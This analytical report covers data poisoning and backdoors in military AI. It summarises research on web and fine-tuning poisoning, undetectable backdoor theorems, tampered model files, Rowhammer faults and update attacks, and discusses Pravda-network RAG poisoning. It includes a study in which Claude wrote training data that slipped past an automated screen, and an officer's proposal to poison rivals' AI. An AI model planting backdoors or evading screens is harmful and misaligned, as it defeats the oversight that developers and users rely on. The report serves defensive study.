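Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get them past the software that collects and filters web pages. Some earlier proposals targeted known sources, for example by editing Wikipedia or buying web addresses listed in a public dataset. Graf and colleagues studied a cruder method, in which automated accounts post comments on other people's websites.

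They estimated the chance that such a comment would reach a training set by multiplying the chances of passing each stage. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments that the team inserted. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

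Most of those attempts would go to pages without comments. By the same figures, an attacker who could pick out the right pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if the comments stayed up and the archive copied the pages again. The researchers inserted their text into stored copies of pages to avoid harming anyone, so they did not test it against moderators or spam filters. Their estimate also depends on the filters behind one open dataset, Dolma 3, and commercial developers may filter differently.

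Whether poisoning succeeds also depends on the content of the planted text. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. When the team tried this, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that expressed a belief. So gibberish attacks, which have the best evidence in pre-training, may be among the easier kinds to remove, while ordinary-looking propaganda is more likely to get through.

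Planted beliefs may work differently from backdoors. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The models clearly shifted towards the favoured company. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

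Ordinary text also contains many other opinions about Boeing and Airbus, but none about a secret trigger phrase. The result with 250 documents therefore does not mean that 250 articles can make a model repeat a false story as true. News coverage has blurred this point. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, an article on the Czech site Volny, reported that 250 documents were enough to get information into a model of any size.

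### Fine-tuning and the effect of clean data

An attacker who can alter fine-tuning data can try to make a model comply with harmful requests, not just produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and scored about as well as before on standard tests. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They note that hostile agents could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

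Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer only in German. They then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on a model's output can pass its habits to another copy of the same model even when the text seems unrelated, an effect known as subliminal learning. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result.

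The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, including in a test that resembles the white-square backdoor in tank pictures. The researchers fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them 7. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the fine-tuning data.

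Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model could link the German habit to either one. Fine-tuning mostly links it to the task, which is the larger feature of the text, and an ordinary conversation does not contain that task. Clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. The team puts this into a simple statistical model, in which *L* is the share of the habit that appears when a user mentions the trigger in conversation:

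*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly fine-tuning holds the model to its old responses to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is then about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples but stays at 3% if they are unrelated. The formula is only a sketch and does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data.

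A military that fine-tunes a model on both a supplier's reports and its own could miss a backdoor if it tests the supplier's batch by training a model on that batch alone. The test might find nothing wrong, but mixing the batch with similar, trustworthy reports could then bring out the backdoor. A useful test would have to use the same mixture as the final system. The evidence is still limited to small models and mostly to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers also made the poisoned data themselves and did not test pre-training.

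Screening the content of each example also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass an automated screen, similar to one Anthropic uses, but make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the screen is one of several defences. Outside attackers usually could not practise against a developer's private screen, but they could if the developer relied on published filters. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers run such filters on their own text before planting it.

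### Poisoning what a model reads while in use

Retrieval gives the model only the passages that best match a user's question, so an attacker needs a false document that ranks highly in the search and looks credible enough for the model to use. The attacker does not need to know which model the system runs. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, and describes it as placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search. A planted document can also contain instructions to the model, which the model may follow because it receives instructions and documents as one stream of text.

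How hard this is depends on the collection. With a curated store like that of the US Army's recruiting chatbot, an attacker would need the right to edit it or influence over whoever fills it. A system that searches the open web accepts documents from anyone, so the attacker's main obstacle is competition from accurate pages on the same subject. Some subjects have few such pages, a gap researchers call a data void. A false article about the fate of a small village, for example, may be the only match.

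### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to exploit these openings is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It then had more than 190 sites in many languages, and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than doing their own reporting, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, mostly through machine translation, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025).

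The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, argued in early 2025 that so many articles with so few readers must have another audience. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers called the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming", but spoke only of a "potential intent". NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, went further, saying that the network was deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, Meduza (2025) reported. Other accounts describe the aim as flooding training data. The distinction matters for defence because a developer can block a site from search results in a day but cannot easily remove its text from a trained model.

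Four tests give very different impressions of how often chatbots repeat such material. NewsGuard and an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), both tested claims from the Pravda network. Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the research group Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used questions about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore.

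| Test | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 3 broad and 10 very specific claims | 4 | 5% of 416 |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from the sanctioned foundation | 5 | 16.6% of about 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | 2 | 70% and 71% of 128 each |

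Much of the difference between these results comes from the choice of questions and from what each group counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all the answers. Both figures are well above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but the questions were selected for being hard.

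Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the problem better than deliberate grooming. Only 8% of the answers in their test cited Pravda sites. Nearly all of those answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and all responded to very specific claims rather than widely debunked ones. They argue that successful grooming should show up across all kinds of questions. Their evidence counts against the idea that the network has broadly changed what models say, but the 416 answers came from only 13 different questions, each asked 32 times, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Both explanations can also be true, as they partly concede when they note that someone may create an information gap artificially. A network that publishes in 80 countries on subjects nobody else covers will often supply the only page a search can find, whatever its owners intended.

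Later results fit this account. In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false news claims of all kinds 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Its editor attributed the rise to chatbots now searching the web for answers to questions they once declined, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha. The rate was still more than 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). However, reporters at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in response to only 2 of 30 queries, according to Volny. OpenAI also objected to the Demos study, saying that the OpenAI model it tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was no longer in use and had never powered the public ChatGPT, Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reported.

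None of the four tests used a sample of the questions that people actually ask, so they do not show how often an ordinary user meets such claims. They are mainly evidence about retrieval, since a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a story that never entered its training data. It is unknown whether the network has changed any model's weights. Its text could enter training data through Wikipedia, for instance, where contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's domains from their training data as a precaution.

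Blocking the sites during retrieval does not reliably keep their claims out of answers. Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then drew on the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK, The Decoder reported. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and 1 with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the same claims may have reached Claude through other sites.

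### Open sources inside secret systems

Intelligence analysts routinely ask questions that fall into a data void, though most chatbot users may rarely do so. In GDI's main example, Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but according to GDI it had not. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had captured the village, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as a fact. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. An officer planning a supply route would need that caveat, but another program could drop it when condensing the answer into a single line or a coloured area on a map.

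Decision-support systems combine secret reports with commercial and open material because the secret sources do not cover everything. A secret network keeps outsiders from reading what is on it, but it does not ensure that an imported news article is true. An adversary who cannot get into the network may still be able to write something that the network will import. The adversary's text may also arrive indirectly, in a digest that a commercial supplier sells and that its own language model wrote from web pages.

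Hershkovitz argues that this differs from ordinary propaganda because the reader never has to see the planted text. The officer sees only a summary shaped by a false article. He also warns that people and machines can share the same distortion. An analyst who doubts a system's answer may check it on Wikipedia, but if the system drew on the same page, or on a model trained on it, a match between the page and the answer would confirm nothing.

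Repetition can mislead analysts in a similar way even when nobody has tampered with a model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a village has fallen, and that an independent report of its capture is three times as likely if it has fallen as if it has not. Three such reports raise the probability to 87%. If all three are copies of one report, they should count as one, which raises it only to 43%. If the original came from a ministry that would have announced the capture either way, the estimate should stay at 20%. The Pravda sites copy the same state media and Telegram channels in many languages, so a system that counts web addresses as separate sources could make this mistake automatically. Analysts have always had to guard against circular reporting, but a system that merges sources before anyone reads them can remove the signs they would use to recognise it.

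## Altering the model, its code or its updates

An attacker who poisons training data has to rely on training to produce the fault, but one who can reach the model itself can alter it directly. On its way to a drone, a detector may pass through a contractor's computers, a public repository, the software that prepares it for a particular chip, and the memory of the machine that runs it. The vendor then sends new versions. An attacker can make a change at any of these points without touching the training data, so inspecting the data will not reveal it.

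| Point of change | Access the attacker needs | What the victim may notice | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by a contractor | Control of the training run | Nothing in ordinary tests | Some designs survive any amount of fine-tuning |
| File in a public repository | An account that can publish or replace files | Somewhat lower accuracy | Fine-tuning removes it only in some cases |
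| Network structure | Ability to edit the model's design | An unexplained branch, on close reading | Survives retraining, which changes only the weights |
| Libraries and compilers | Ability to alter a tool the developer uses | Usually nothing, since the design looks clean | Returns whenever the developer uses the tool again |
| Memory of the running model | A program on the same computer | Accuracy a few points lower | Until someone reloads the model |
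| Updates | Control of the vendor's build or delivery system | Perhaps changed behaviour after an update | As long as the customer accepts updates |

### Backdoors that a trainer can hide

A military without enough computers or specialists can hire a company to train a model. The military receives the finished weights and tests them on images it kept back from the company. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

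In their definition, a dishonest training program returns a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the classifier reverses its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Encryption is secure in the same limited sense, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

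One version of the theorem covers customers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs this assumption. The contractor adds a part to the model that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The fine detail of an ordinary picture has practically no chance of forming a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the contractor adjusts the detail to form one, the model gives whatever answer the contractor wants. A defender who captures such a picture cannot use it to make others, because each signature fits only one message. This version is not designed to hide the checking part from someone who examines the network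 itself.

A stronger version covers customers who have the weights, the network's design and all the training data. It applies only to two simple kinds of network. One of them, called random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of a sum:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The program draws the numbers in *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest contractor draws each *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key *k*, the product *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the sign of every term and of the total. If a positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "truck", the model now classifies a tank as a truck.

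Without the key, the altered numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Telling them apart from real draws is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption methods rely on the same kind of problem. The other network has a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that no efficient program can find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

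In the stronger version, the contractor tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could therefore verify that the contractor ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers or require proof of where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs add considerably to the contractor's work. The proofs are also much harder to apply when the customer is buying expertise as well as computing power, because there is no agreed program to check.

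Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. The researchers showed how to convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and that ordinary training steps do not change. A customer would notice if a whole model stopped learning, but the contractor might protect only the part that contains the backdoor. Ordinary training leaves most natural designs of the signature check unchanged even without this conversion. The researchers left open whether the backdoors in random features survive further training.

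### How far the theorem reaches

The stronger version does not cover modern detectors, because training adjusts many of their layers. Even where the lattice-based backdoor applies, the contractor adds the same key, *k*, to every input, so a defender who obtains one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger deceptive inputs for the same model. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner little that an ordinary evasion attack would not.

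Their own construction does give the trainer a provable advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. The weights of an honest model and a backdoored one are statistically so close that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. However, the first layer must be random and fixed, and the other layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The key lets an attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. This might make two unlike objects match, but it does not directly make the model mistake a tank for a truck.

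The lattice-based backdoor is also fairly easy to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, one of whom lists an NSA address, built it with two standard Python libraries. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 86.9% of answers at first and 99.8% after the team changed one setting, while a random key reversed about half, as expected by chance. The team found no significant difference between the models in six statistical tests. But the inputs had at most 128 numbers each, and the team warns that the security assumption may mean nothing at that size. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further training.

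A customer that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to remove its effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their example is a program that should add two numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask it to add the results, so that *u* cancels out. With three calls to the program, the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many choices of *u* is almost certainly right. An attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting the answer for one particular pair of numbers, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

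This works because addition follows a known rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to others. The team proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. They also proved that no such method can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody knows a comparable rule that links the pixels of one tank picture to those of other random pictures, so the method does not yet protect a drone's detector.

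A simpler defense is to add random noise to several copies of an input and combine the model's answers. This can cancel a faint trigger without knowing about the backdoor, but more noise makes the model less accurate, and a contractor who knows how much noise the customer adds can design a stronger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues write in the later paper that the contractor can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen one, so all the noisy copies would give the same wrong answer.

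An attacker who can only mislabel training data has less power than a contractor who can alter the model directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the victim's model must learn the trigger rule from the labels. If 5,000 labelled examples are enough for that, a defender with 5,000 examples, each marked as triggering the backdoor or not, can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. But the defender must collect the examples, which is difficult if the trigger is rare. The result also does not apply to attackers who change the weights or the random numbers directly.

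### Tampered files in public repositories

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious publisher could do by changing the weights of a finished image classifier. They used three types of network and three public image collections, and averaged each result over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the attack success rate was at least 93% for every network. On the collections of house numbers and traffic signs, it ranged from 60.8% to 95.5% and varied widely between runs.

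Three published detection tools did little better than guessing. Their average advantage, the share of backdoored models they flagged minus the share of clean models they flagged, was 0.12 out of a possible 1. The team also proved that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights, if sparse principal component analysis, a standard statistical problem, is computationally hard. The proof extends the idea of the 2022 theorem to networks that people actually download.

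But the guarantee does not seem to hold fully in the experiments. Adding only noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while adding the backdoor lowered it by about 6 to 9 points in two of the three network types. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so on average it would have distinguished the backdoored models from those with only noise. The proof applies as a network's layers grow ever wider, and the layers in the experiments were evidently not wide enough. The third type, a vision transformer, lost less than 1.5 points, which few buyers would notice. Even a larger loss would alert only a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect, and a malicious publisher could misstate that in the model's description.

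After the models were fine-tuned on 1% of the training images, the attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for one network on traffic signs, but stayed at or above 99% for two networks on CIFAR-10. So an armed force cannot count on removing a backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own images.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, describes attackers who add code that runs when a user loads the model, or who hide pieces of malware among the weights. Retraining does not protect against the added code, because the user has to load the model before retraining it. The agency recommends formats that store only weights and cannot run code. These formats block the added code but do not remove a backdoor in the weights.

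### Changed structures and altered tools

A network's design is the arrangement of its layers and the calculations that connect them. An attacker who can edit it can add a branch that does nothing until it detects the trigger. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights around the branch but does not remove it, and neither does training from scratch if the developer reuses the design. An engineer who reads the design carefully may find the branch, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that triggers spread across several branches routinely evade tools that check one path at a time, and that formal verification stalls on models with billions of weights.

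An attacker may not need to change the model's design to insert a backdoor. Before a model can run on a drone's processor, a program called a compiler often has to translate it into instructions for that chip. The survey describes attacks that insert the backdoor at this stage, so the developer's copy of the model remains clean. If the developer finds and removes the backdoor but keeps using the same corrupted build system, that system can reinsert it unnoticed.

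The 2022 theorem suggests that attackers could also target the software library that supplies random numbers. In the random-feature construction, they would need to change nothing else. An armed force could train such a model itself, with trusted staff and clean data, and the model could still contain a foreign intelligence service's backdoor. IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the theorem, on a precedent from cryptography, the widely used random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which turned out to contain a backdoor. Nobody has shown this attack on the kind of network that detectors use.

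### Memory faults in a running model

A computer copies a model's weights into memory before using them, and an attacker can change that copy without touching the stored file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The program needs no special privileges, but it has to run on the same physical computer as the model. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker has a copy of the weights and has already mapped which memory cells flip, since this differs from chip to chip.

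In tests on a desktop computer with memory from three manufacturers, using two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was close to 90% with every memory module. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. Earlier attacks were less reliable because they were designed to flip particular bits without accounting for others that flip at the same time. One reduced a model's accuracy on clean images to 52.5% on one memory module, a drop that users would probably notice.

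Much of the attack's success came from the trigger itself, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that covered about a tenth of the picture and was designed to push the model towards the attacker's answer. On one of the classifiers, the patch alone misled an undamaged model 62% of the time when the weights used 8 bits each and 49% when they used 32. Memory faults raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

The change disappears when someone reloads the model from storage, and retraining from the stored file also produces a clean model. This limits the damage but makes the attack hard to investigate, because an auditor who loads the saved file examines a clean copy. The model would lose only a little accuracy, and users would need labelled images to measure the loss. The most exposed systems are shared servers that keep one copy of a model running for a long time. To attack a drone's onboard computer this way,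 an enemy would first have to get a program onto it, and could probably do more direct damage with that access.

### Updates

Control of a vendor's updates can last as long as the customer keeps accepting them, whereas a memory fault lasts only until the next restart. When a military approves a model, its testers have examined one set of weights and code. The next version arrives through the same channel, and the system has to accept files from that channel to receive corrections. A digital signature does not help if the attacker controls the vendor's build system, since the vendor will sign the corrupted version as its own.

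If fine-tuning weakens a backdoor or engineers replace the infected weights, an attacker who controls updates can restore the backdoor in a later one. The attacker can also study the customer's tests and adapt to them, send the corrupted version to only one customer, or withdraw it before an inspection, and no other route allows all of this.

The attacker's timing matters most. Suppose the customer's tests have a 10% chance of catching each corrupted update. They would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 corrupted updates, but only a 10% chance of catching the corruption if the attacker sends 19 honest updates and corrupts the last, just before an offensive. That chance may be even lower if the honest updates make the testers less careful. A supplier can also change after the customer has vetted it. New Zealand's NCSC warns that control over a supplier may shift over time, and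 calls for ongoing assessments partly for this reason.

Refusing updates would leave known faults unfixed and the model out of date as conditions change. An untampered update also replaces the weights, which removes most backdoors that an attacker inserted by other means. The customer could repeat the full approval for each version, but this would use up much of the time that projects such as the US Navy's AMMO are meant to save.

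Some systems also change without a clear new version to approve. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that developers will fine-tune a model periodically or even continuously on data from its operations. Each round changes the weights that testers approved, and some of the data may come from sensors that an enemy can influence.

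## What attacks have been seen, and how they differ from ordinary errors

Nearly every attack described so far was an experiment in which researchers poisoned their own data or altered their own models. Hershkovitz lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, none involving a military AI system in service.

### Known cases and official warnings

Two of the four cases on that list are research demonstrations. A 2018 study found that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In 2023 researchers demonstrated that small changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public collection of web images, could enter the training data of large models. The other two cases involve public information. In 2016, users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, quickly changed how it behaved. Researchers suspect, but have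 not proved, that the pro-Russian Pravda network is intended to influence chatbots.

A public list with no military cases is weak evidence that none have happened. Armed forces have good reason to keep such failures secret, and a backdoor can stay inactive until a crisis. Hershkovitz also considers the methods for tracing poisoning immature, so a military could record an attack as an ordinary fault.

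Attackers may also have had easier options. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined attacks that hide objects from US military AI. They judged many of them infeasible in the field because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and have no practical way to deliver the attack. An army that can hide a tank under a net has less reason to corrupt the AI that detects tanks. But the study covered evasion, not poisoning, and the Pentagon has since given millions of staff access to commercial language models trained on public text.

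Officials warn of a wider danger than these cases show. In 2025, the NSA and its partners listed poisoned data among the main risks to AI systems. Defense One (2026) reported that in August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley's warning was about deceiving people, which does not require access to any model.

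Some warnings also go further than the laboratory results. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* tells defence contractors that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. That figure comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues, who did not test online posting or the largest commercial models.

### A proposal to poison rivals' data

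At least one American officer, the army lawyer Major Aaron Conti, has argued publicly that the United States should poison other countries' military AI. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appeared in Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's online forum at the West Point military academy, which does not endorse what it publishes. The article is a personal opinion and not evidence that such a programme exists.

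Conti wants US agencies to corrupt the training data of rival reconnaissance and targeting systems in peacetime, so that enemy drones later misidentify American vehicles. He expects recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme to be the most effective way to do this, but also the hardest and riskiest.

Conti's legal argument rests mainly on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the US government's role. Covert action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He adds Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work, and a Defense Department manual, DoDM 5240.01. He reads the manual as letting the department's intelligence units exploit foreign military technology, including by poisoning, under proper authority, although it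 does not define specific cyber techniques. He also cites Joint Publication 3-05, the doctrine for special operations, which provides for secret groundwork before a conflict. Other intelligence agencies would lead the operation, and the Defense Department would provide technical support.

The covert-action statute is the strongest part of this argument. Rules for gathering intelligence only weakly support corrupting the systems that agencies gain access to. A presidential finding bears only on whether American law permits the operation, not whether international law does.

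Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but would apply three of its principles as policy. Planners should target only military systems, avoid excessive civilian harm and seek a concrete military advantage. To limit harm to civilians, they should design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

In the TNO experiment, poisoned detectors also labelled many unpatched pictures as military trucks, which suggests that it would be hard to guarantee that a backdoor responds only to its patch. An enemy drone with the same fault might attack a civilian lorry. Attacks on simpler classifiers have been more precise, but a foreign agency would rarely get to test its backdoor on the finished weapon.

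Conti concedes that a rival might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States for civilian deaths, but argues that the rival would still fight less effectively and that doubts about its AI might push it back to slower human decisions. The risk to civilians depends heavily on whether commanders distrust a faulty targeting system enough to switch it off, or keep firing because they do not care about its errors. Conti also expects retaliation, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

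The damage could also spread beyond the military target. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco argue that militaries get better results by combining secret data with commercial and open sources, but that this exposes civilians to attacks on the shared data. For example, an agency that planted false ship positions to mislead a targeting system could also mislead insurers and port operators who buy the same data. Bresnick and Probasco warn of economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation, even if the attacker meant only to fool a weapon.

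The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is more measured about escalation, arguing that states will respond to the effects on the ground, whether or not AI was involved, but that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. By that reasoning, poisoning that only makes a detector less accurate might provoke little reaction, while poisoning that sends a missile into a town would be as dangerous as any other attack. The two sides might also disagree about what caused the strike.

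### The Chinese ship

Two errors during the 2026 war with Iran, neither with a known attacker, show how hard it would be to establish a cause. In September, CNN cited four unnamed sources in reporting that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a special operations analyst used a chatbot that drew on signals intelligence and open sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst asked about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the report, which looked like any other when it reached commanders. Aircraft were already in the air when officials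 examined the report more closely, found that its content came from AI and stopped the operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify the cargo or the destination, but Bresnick and Probasco write that analysts believed the parts were going to Iran. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

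The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, a claim invented by the model. That is the most likely explanation, since chatbots do this without enemy interference. But the chatbot also read open sources, so an outsider could in principle have planted a false document about the cargo, or one with hidden instructions to the model, and the analyst would have seen much the same answer. To identify the cause, investigators would need the exact question, the version of the model and every passage the software retrieved. If no passage mentioned nuclear parts, the fault probably lay in the model. If one did, they could trace who had published it and when.

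An enemy might have welcomed a clash between American and Chinese forces, but that motive is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that attacks cause one in 100 serious errors, and that 90% of attacks but only 10% of ordinary errors would benefit an enemy. An error that benefits an enemy would have only about an 8% chance of being an attack. Evidence that is 50 times as likely after an attack as after an accident, such as a forged manifest among the retrieved passages, would raise the chance to 82%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why investigators need logs more than theories about who benefited.

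### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported at least 168.

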